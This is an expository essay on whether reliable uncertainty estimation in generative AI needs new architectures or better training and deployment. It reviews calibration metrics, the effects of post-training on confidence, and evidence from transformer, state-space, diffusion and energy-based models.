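# Does reliable uncertainty estimation in generative AI need new architectures, or better deployment?

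## What a reliable estimate of uncertainty is, and the two positions

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how much trust each output of a model deserves. In its simplest form, a system attaches to every answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the answer is right. Generative AI systems, which write text or make images instead of choosing from a short list of labels as older systems did, are often poor at this. A chatbot's wrong answers usually sound as fluent and confident as its right ones.

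Unreliable uncertainty estimates are a nuisance for a person who reads every answer with care, but a barrier when software acts on the output unsupervised. Suppose an insurer uses a model that sorts claims correctly 95% of the time. If the errors mostly fall among claims with low confidence scores, staff can review only those claims. If nothing sets the errors apart, staff have to check every claim or accept the losses. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, concluded that a model of the second kind cannot automate the task. Diogo Almeida founded TypeSafe, a company that sells an alternative, after working at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT. His conclusion is a little too strong, since some tasks tolerate one error in twenty, but it holds wherever a single error is expensive.

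A model's good track record does not show which of its outputs need checking. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the past success of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, justifies believing that its next prediction will be true or nearly so. Applied to the insurer's model, the same reasoning supports the same 95% trust in every output.

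A system with a usable uncertainty score can answer when the score is below a threshold and otherwise abstain or pass the case to a person, a practice known as selective answering. *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models* (Panov, 2025) gives an illustration in which a threshold keeps 70% of the answers and raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. The user sees the correct author of *1984*, but "Toronto" as the capital of Canada has a high uncertainty score, so the user sees "I don't know" instead. How well selective answering works depends on where the score comes from.

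### From text to a probability

Most current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists in two steps: attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The stack of layers is called the backbone. Its final output at the last token is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which is the model's internal representation of the text so far.

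The readout comes next. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get one score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

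That product is the probability of a particular wording. Panov gives the example of a model that recommends seeing a "doctor" with probability 50% and a "physician" with probability 50%. The probability is split between two words, but the advice is the same. Similarly, a model asked when and where Covid-19 started may split 60 to 40 between giving the date first and giving the place first, with no doubt about either fact. Length also distorts the product. If every token has probability 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a hundred-token answer scores about 0.006, although nothing suggests that the longer answer is false. Researchers often correct for length by averaging over tokens, but this doesn't solve the problem of synonyms.

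The opposite error is more dangerous. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, so a false statement that reads like a natural continuation can receive a high probability, as *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) points out. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a fluent statement that is false or has no support.)

The gap between how probable a wording is and how probable it is to be true narrows when the answer is a single token from a short list, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question. The token probability is then very nearly a probability over answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the measured confidence still depends on choices such as which tokens count as the answer.

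A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "80%", is a stated confidence, and the model generates it like any other text. Token probability and stated confidence can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that either may be well calibrated while the other is not. Most users and downstream software see only the text, not the token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

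A confidence score can be good in two senses. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers given a score of 80% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right, and we assign confidence to its answers in three ways. The "constant" scheme gives every answer 0.5. The "graded" scheme gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which is right. The "overconfident" scheme uses the same two groups but gives 0.95 to the first and 0.75 to the second.

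| Scheme | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

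$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. Lower values are better. For the overconfident scheme, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.55, each covering half the answers, which gives 0.35.

The constant scheme is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half the answers are right. But it is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because any threshold accepts all ten or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same observation about a model that always predicts with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that a system can flag its own mistakes, since a vendor could get one by reporting the system's average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

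AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. In the graded scheme, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of the 25 possible pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half a win gives 20 out of 25, or 0.80. In the constant scheme every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50, the same as a coin flip.

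The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is again better. A right answer at 0.8 costs 0.04 and a wrong one at 0.8 costs 0.64, so confident errors dominate the total. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. To see why, let the true chance of being right be *q* and the reported confidence *p*. The expected score is

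$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting a higher or lower number can only worsen the expected score.

*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty here is a property of the question set, and with half the answers right it is 0.25 for all three schemes. Resolution measures how well a scheme separates better answers from worse, and it is subtracted from the score. The two groups are right 80% and 20% of the time, each 0.3 away from the average, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The graded scheme therefore scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The overconfident scheme has the same resolution, but a calibration penalty of about 0.16 raises its score to 0.32, which is worse than the score of the scheme that does not separate its answers at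 all.

Yet the overconfident scheme is far more useful than the constant one. Anyone with labelled examples can learn that "0.95" means 0.8 and "0.75" means 0.2, apply that correction to new answers and obtain the graded scheme. This is called recalibration, and it needs no change to the model. No such correction can make the constant scheme distinguish between answers, because every answer has the same number and would receive the same corrected number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That is fair when software uses the raw numbers directly. But when an operator has labelled data from the task at hand, discrimination is harder to obtain than calibration, so a design that improves only calibration adds little.

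These measures have limits. Calibration is a property of large numbers of cases, so ten answers are far too few to establish it, and ECE changes with the choice of bins. Averages also hide rare but serious errors. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that a method with an AUROC of 0.80 has still failed if it gives high confidence to one critical falsehood, and that easy cases inflate the average. They propose limiting false alarms on correct answers to a very low rate, such as below 0.1%, and counting how many errors the method still catches.

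All these measures also require judging whether each answer was right. That is easy for arithmetic or multiple choice but not for a page of free text, and Chen and colleagues show that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes with the cut-off for calling an answer correct. Most standard benchmarks do have clear right and wrong answers, so the lack of calibration reporting is hard to excuse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

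### Chance and ignorance

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by their source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the right probability for heads is 0.5, and a record of a million earlier tosses would not improve on it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official is a settled fact, but a model whose training data barely mentioned the official may give two towns similar probabilities, and one more document could be enough to settle which is correct.

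In language, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from a vague question. "Who won the final?" has many correct answers until someone names the sport and the year. The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieving documents or training further when it is epistemic. When the question is vague, asking the user what they meant would often be better than either. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either the coin or the birthplace, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and some researchers take that as a reason to want different models.

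### The two positions

One group of researchers and companies holds that reliable uncertainty estimation requires a different kind of model. Almeida is among the most explicit. TypeSafe's product, Jev, returns probabilities over answers that the caller has fixed in advance instead of writing text, and the company attributes this to a new architecture and a new training method. The best argument for this position is that a text generator spreads its probabilities over wordings, as described above, and that when a user asks for a confidence figure, the figure is just more wording. Seifried (2026), in *What if AI Knew When to Say "I Don't Know"?*, calls such figures "performance on demand" and objects that the model does not track how well founded its claims are. On this view, the network should be built to compute the probability of the answer directly, whereas a text generator produces it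 only as a by-product.

Others reach a similar conclusion. *Your AI sounds confident but that doesn't mean it's right*, from the AI safety laboratory LawZero, describes confidence scores, human review and filters as patches that leave a model's basic behaviour unchanged. LawZero wants trustworthiness designed in from the start. It cites a Stanford study in which commercial research tools from established legal publishers gave incorrect or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) puts random variables inside the network and argues that useful uncertainty "can be built into the computation itself".

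Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, goes furthest in arguing for new architectures. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he treated large language models as essentially a dead end and called for systems that learn to predict the world from video, sensor data and other noisy inputs. His case is about intelligence in general, but uncertainty has long been part of it. LeCun (2022) pointed out that a network trained to make a single prediction will average all the plausible outcomes, which produces a blurred image in video.

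Others think that transparency and careful use matter more than architecture. Philogène (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, ask why*, called for transparency, traceability and explainable reasoning in business AI. Stravito, the company Philogène co-founded, develops this view at length in *Leaning into Uncertainty* (2026). It recommends that every claim link to its source and that gaps in the evidence appear as prominently as the findings, and it opposes combining the strength of the evidence into one score. The strongest version of this argument is about what people need in order to decide. Even if a figure of "70%" is perfectly calibrated, a manager can't tell from it whether the weak point is an old survey or a missing one, or whether another week of research would change the choice.

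A more technical argument for the same side is that existing transformers already contain the information needed to estimate uncertainty, but developers have neglected to train for it, measure it or use it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when researchers estimate confidence from repeated samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting doubt, and propose changing how benchmarks are scored.

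TypeSafe and Stravito each sell what they recommend, and they have different customers in mind. TypeSafe wants software to act alone, so a paragraph of reasoning is useless without a number to compare with a threshold. Stravito serves people who make a few large decisions and have time to read. Specifying the use resolves part of the dispute, but the two still disagree about where reliable numbers come from, which is a factual question.

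### Architecture, training and deployment

That question is hard to answer while "architecture" covers so much. A generative system has a structure (its backbone and readout), a training history that set its weights, and a deployment. Deployment covers everything operators do once the weights are fixed, including how they sample answers, recalibrate scores, set thresholds, route cases to staff and display results. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar division. It recommends testing new architectures and pre-training recipes for calibration, and treats the choice of prompts for a finished model as a separate way to control uncertainty.

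Proposals to change the architecture vary greatly in how much they would change. LeCun would replace the backbone and most of the training data. The variational design swaps the ordinary units in each layer's feed-forward network for random ones and keeps the rest of the transformer, so the paper describes the backbone as unchanged.

Adding a new readout is an even smaller change. Sarfati and colleagues froze all the weights of two finished language models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer to a forecasting question would be correct. The probe is a small classifier that pools the model's internal representations over the whole text and computes a weighted sum. The training set contained 11,835 attempts at 3,945 questions with known outcomes. On 2,960 new attempts, the probe's probabilities had a much lower calibration error than the models'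 verbal confidence estimates. Because the weights were frozen, the information the probe used must already have been in the models' representations.

This result is evidence against the claim that transformers cannot represent their own uncertainty. It fits better with the view that text is a bad channel for reporting it. A typed decision model such as Jev could in principle work the same way, with a familiar backbone and a readout that has one score for each permitted answer, and its maker could truthfully call that a new architecture. However, the probe was trained on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and the labels may have contributed as much to the result as the readout did.

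Labels belong to training, which fits neither position neatly. In a talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *What's next after RLHF?* (2026), an audience member asked Almeida an architectural question, about training a classifier head, in effect a second readout, alongside pre-training. Almeida declined to go into it and gave a simplified view instead. In this account, pretrained models are already very capable, and the problem lies not in pre-training but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of post-training in which human preferences between answers set the target. Visible doubt is easy to spot and penalise, so the model learns to sound sure. Although Almeida's company advertises a new architecture, this diagnosis is mostly about training. It is close to that of Kalai and colleagues, who draw no architectural conclusion from it. Almeida adds that each new training objective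 brings its own interface, which is one way a change in training can lead to a change in structure.

Chen and colleagues also blur the distinction between changing a model's architecture and changing its training or deployment. They call for engineering uncertainty "directly into the system architecture", but the remedies they list under that heading are post-training and conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that operators can apply to a finished model. LawZero argues that altering training methods is not enough, but explains its own system partly by what it is rewarded for during training.

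Training can also strengthen confidence information that the pretrained model already contains. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning and found that this sharpened an existing confidence-related structure. Defenders of the transformer can point out that the structure was present before this training, while critics can reply that ordinary post-training had left it largely unused and that users never saw it.

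A fair test of the architectural claim would keep the data and the training objective fixed and vary only the backbone or only the readout. A new model trained for calibration differs from an ordinary chatbot trained to please people in both architecture and objective, so either difference could explain a better score for the new model.

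## The probabilities a transformer already produces, and whether other backbones do better

Ordinary pretraining already rewards accurate probabilities. At each position in a text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If the true distribution of the next token is *q* and the model predicts *p*, the expected loss is

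$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = H(q) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy *H(q)* measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so any departure from the true probabilities increases the loss.

No real model reaches that minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why calibration can appear anyway, using a weaker property called local loss optimality, which means that no simple adjustment to the model's outputs would lower its loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in one of two possible answers. Lowering its confidence to 60% in those cases would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. This adjustment depends only on the model's own confidence, so it should be easy to learn, and a well-trained model should already include it. A small model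 can therefore be calibrated even if it lacks most facts.

The same reasoning gives a way to test a finished model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and fits a correction to its predicted probabilities that takes only those probabilities as input. If the correction lowers the loss on held-out text, the model's calibration error is at least as large as the gain. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of good calibration, because a better correction might exist.

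### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities are enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for open ones, where the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's possible answers by meaning and define its semantic confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. If the model is semantically calibrated, that group is right on about 70% of the questions where its probability is 70%, for example.

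They proved that a model has this property exactly when no adjustment in one family can lower its loss. Each adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the leading answer, by an amount that depends on the semantic confidence. But a language model writes one token at a time, so to make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the answer's first token, before any answer exists. That is easy only if the model can already estimate how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer.

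For calibration about meanings, the model must also be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it does not need to know which answer is correct. The argument assumes that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, an assumption with only partial theoretical support. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on, for example, a test built from common human misconceptions.

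Their experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They asked for answers in three styles (a short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning) and ran more than 650 evaluations in all.

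Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made much difference, and even some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. To test the extra condition directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Where the add-on predicted accurately, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

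The pattern did not hold when models reasoned step by step on mathematics. A model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the working, so the condition fails. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers, so its share of the samples understated how often it was right. This is a safer error than overconfidence, but reasoning before answering is now standard in leading models. The favourable result applies to base models that answer immediately, which few people use.

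Calibration also worsens as outputs get longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their log loss on human text, which should match in a calibrated model. Entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, and quality fell. Models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters accumulated this error at similar rates, so increasing model size alone is unlikely to remove it. The usual remedy, stopping the model from choosing improbable tokens, reduces diversity and raises the log loss.

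Cao and colleagues call this accumulation of error a fundamental problem in autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. But they also proved that a model could avoid the trade-off if it had a way to predict the future entropy of its text. As with semantic calibration, success depends on how well the model can predict its own output, and training might improve that without a new backbone.

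### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074. The two versions were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training had not made the model less knowledgeable. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar contrast in calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

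The likely cause is a change of objective. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and training now awards one point for each correct reply. Choosing between the answers in proportion to those probabilities earns 0.52 points on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while always choosing the likelier one earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100% although the evidence has not changed, a shift that log loss would have penalised.

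Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two fine-tuned versions to see which training stage harms calibration. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and still uses log loss. The other had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a proper scoring rule. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the base and supervised versions were better.

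However, supervised fine-tuning may do some harm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could give answers at requested frequencies, such as by choosing among five options with given probabilities. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every training stage, the gap between the requested and actual frequencies was 0.236 in the base model, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Another model also got worse, though its published training involved no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

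The two results are compatible, because producing requested frequencies is a different task from being right as often as one's confidence implies. Even the base models were unreliable at producing requested frequencies. Still, the OLMo-2 figures suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only cause of miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes.

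The chat format also distorts confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rephrasing the question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

For many commercial models, stated confidence is the only kind a user sees, and it can be poorly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that, on a task about humour in edited headlines, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. Recalibration on labelled examples reduced these errors to 0.031 and 0.008. But the Brier scores afterwards were about 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time, so the recalibrated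 confidence still gave little help in deciding which answers to trust.

Post-training can also undo some of the harm it does to calibration, without any change to the architecture. In one test in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195. Rescaling its probabilities reduced the error to 0.113, and fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024.

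### The probability of a whole answer

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of only one wording, so it can understate the model's confidence in the answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05. Its semantic confidence in Paris is 0.95, but the most probable wording has a probability of only 0.5.

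One way around this is to draw many samples and measure how far they agree. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose a measure that needs only one generated answer. The usual measures are based on the logarithmic score, which leads to entropy and so requires an average over all possible answers. They start instead from the zero-one score, which depends only on whether an outcome matches the most likely answer. The uncertainty is then 1 − *p*(*y\**), where *y\** is the most probable output.

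Finding that output exactly is impractical, since the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Their approximation, G-NLL, takes the most probable token at each step and adds up the negative logarithms:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This greedy method can miss the most probable string. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, the method picks A. But if the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the string that starts with B is more probable, at 0.36 against 0.30. In practice, a wider search improved the results only slightly.

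Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on six language models and three question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five methods that each used ten sampled answers. It had the highest score in 13 of 18 settings. This is a strong result for a score that takes so little compute, and it shows that ordinary token probabilities contain useful information about errors.

G-NLL does not account for synonyms, however. The Paris example above has a G-NLL of about 0.69, and so does a question on which the model is split evenly between Paris and Lyon. The method works best when answers are short and can be worded in few ways. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, AUROC was 0.726 for short phrases but 0.649 for full sentences, with the same language model judging correctness in both cases. Aichberger and colleagues also found that correcting for length can make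 the score worse. Asking for a short answer can therefore make a transformer's score much more useful to operators.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The idea that architecture determines calibration comes largely from research on images. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but much more overconfident. They linked the overconfidence to greater depth and width, among other factors. For several years, many researchers took this to mean that improving accuracy made calibration worse.

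In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found instead that newer image models without convolutions, including transformers, were among the best calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, so they suggested that architecture was a major factor. This is probably the best evidence that the choice of backbone matters for calibration.

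Nakkiran and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed record of image classifiers, based on training practice. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of image classifiers usually care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. This can improve accuracy while ruining calibration. The explanation fits the uniformly good results for base language models, but all the families they tested use transformers, so the backbone could also have an effect.

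A controlled comparison has to train every network the same way. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao et al., 2024) came close to this on a large scale, measuring the calibration of more than 100,000 networks from an architecture search. But these were small convolutional image classifiers, so the benchmark can't show how transformers compare with other backbones.

### State-space and hybrid language models

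There appears to be no published study of language models that measures calibration while changing only the backbone. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives some reason to expect small differences, because it requires log loss and a model that can learn easy adjustments, neither of which is specific to transformers. Architecture can still matter, since an adjustment that one network learns easily may be difficult for another.

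The most established alternatives to the transformer are recurrent models, including state-space models. A transformer's attention can access every earlier token, whereas a recurrent model compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state that it updates with each new one. Hybrids combine attention and recurrence. Developers have already trained suitable models for a controlled test. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares a new state-space design with other backbones at four sizes, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same procedure. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models from one family of training recipes.

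These comparisons measure the models' loss and task performance, not their calibration. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because log loss, like the Brier score, also depends on how well a model separates likely from unlikely outcomes. Repeating the experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues on the base versions of the two Olmo models would test whether their calibration differs, and would take fairly few resources.

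Aichberger and colleagues do provide an uncontrolled comparison. Their six models included the transformer Llama 3.1 and the state-space model Falcon Mamba. The table gives the AUROC of G-NLL for the two families at similar sizes. A language model judged which answers were correct.

| Model | Training | Short answers | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B (transformer) | Pretrained | 0.726 | 0.649 |
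| Falcon Mamba, 7B (state-space) | Pretrained | 0.728 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (transformer) | Instruction-tuned | 0.722 | 0.615 |
| Falcon Mamba, 7B (state-space) | Instruction-tuned | 0.719 | 0.615 |

Three of the four pairs have nearly identical scores, and the transformer is ahead in the fourth. But the two families had different developers and training data, and each model had to detect its own mistakes, which differed between models. AUROC also measures discrimination, not calibration. Based on the table, a large advantage for the state-space backbone looks unlikely, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

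*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) matched the backbones more closely, but for a different task, in which a small network learned to correct a separate language model's probabilities. A transformer did slightly better than two recurrent networks, each with about 600,000 parameters. All three clearly beat simpler correction methods, so having a sequence model that could use the surrounding examples mattered more than which one it was.

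### Diffusion language models

The most common kind of diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The network inside is usually a transformer, so the main change is in how it generates text. That change removes the simple product of token probabilities that G-NLL depends on. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that many of these models can give only a bound on the probability of a text, which makes comparisons with ordinary language models easy to misread.

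Calibration also affects the text a diffusion language model generates. At each step, the model commonly fixes the positions where it is most confident, so a confidently wrong token can become part of the context for everything filled in later. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the order in which positions are fixed influences both the quality of the text and the computation needed to generate it.

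Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested uncertainty scores on four diffusion language models and eight datasets. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are rejected, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is the best possible order. On the model LLaDA-1.5, standard scores based on token probabilities averaged about 0.1, while the best method based on agreement between repeated samples reached 0.36.

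Diffusion does supply its own uncertainty signals. The model's confidence when it fixes each token scored 0.33 without any extra samples. Vazhentsev and colleagues combined this with a measure of how far the intermediate drafts differ in meaning from the final text, since an answer that stops changing early is more likely to be right than one that keeps changing. The combined score came close to the strongest sampling methods while adding roughly a hundredth as much computing time.

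This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that diffusion models are better at detecting their own errors, because the main experiments included no ordinary language model trained on the same data. Detectors trained on labelled examples of the model's hidden states also did well, with the best averaging 0.37 on LLaDA-1.5. As with the probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained on ordinary transformers, the hidden states contained useful information that the standard output scores didn't capture.

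### Energy-based transformers

Energy-based models come closest to the idea of a network that evaluates its own output. Such a model takes a context *x* and a candidate prediction *y* and returns a single number, the energy *E*(*x*, *y*), which is lower when the two fit together better. In principle, energies correspond to probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *e*^(−*E*) over every possible prediction. For images or video, that sum is usually impossible to compute, so the model can rank two predictions by likelihood but can't give the probability of either one.

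Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built a transformer of this kind. To predict the next token, it starts from a random distribution over the vocabulary and calculates the energy of that distribution given the text so far. It then works out which small change would lower the energy most, makes that change and repeats the process:

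$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here *α* sets the size of each step. The model can spend more steps on a difficult token, or produce several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. In examples, common words such as "the" and "but" quickly reached low energies, while the energies of "fox" and "problem" stayed high. Gladstone and colleagues conclude that the model learned to represent uncertainty without explicit training for it.

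That conclusion needs qualifying, because the examples show uncertainty about which word comes next, which ordinary token probabilities already measure, and not about whether a statement is true. Gladstone and colleagues accept that language models can express uncertainty through token probabilities. Their case for energy as a measure of uncertainty is stronger in continuous domains such as video, where standard models have no equivalent to those probabilities.

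The other qualification is that energies may not be comparable across contexts. The training loss compares the final distribution with the correct token and does not directly constrain the energy. Adding to the energy any amount that depends only on the context would leave every step, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Energies can rank candidates for the same context, but training does not guarantee that an energy of 5 means the same thing in two different contexts. A threshold for abstaining is reliable only if it does, so an operator would still have to check the energies against labelled answers.

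The experiments trained the energy-based model and a standard transformer on the same data. In one comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity on its pretraining data (33.4 against 31.4, where lower is better) but better perplexity on three of four other datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so it shares log loss's limitation as a measure of calibration. The models were also small, and the new design needs extra computation to differentiate through its own prediction steps. A direct test would use two such matched models to check whether the energy predicts wrong answers better than the standard transformer's token probabilities do.

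## Why a single probability cannot separate ignorance from chance

Imagine two coins. The first is fair, and the forecaster knows it. The second has an unknown bias: its chance of landing heads, *θ*, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For the first coin, the right probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. For the second, it is the average of all the possible biases, which is also 0.5:

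$$\int_0^1 \theta \, d\theta = \frac{1}{2}$$

A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.5 for both coins, although the uncertainty about the first comes entirely from chance and the uncertainty about the second comes partly from ignorance. Better calibration can't distinguish the two cases, because 0.5 is already correct for both. Neither can a better backbone, as long as the output is one probability per answer. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a new design.

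The missing information makes no difference to a bet on a single toss, because the expected winnings depend only on the 0.5. The same is true of a single decision to accept or reject an answer. But over 100 tosses, the fair coin will almost always give between 35 and 65 heads, while the unknown coin is as likely to give 3 heads as 50. An insurer that applies one doubtful estimate to thousands of similar claims faces the same kind of risk as someone betting repeatedly on the unknown coin, because if the estimate is wrong, the errors all go the same way. The missing information also matters if the forecaster can learn more first. Ten practice tosses would improve the forecast for the unknown coin but not for the fair one.

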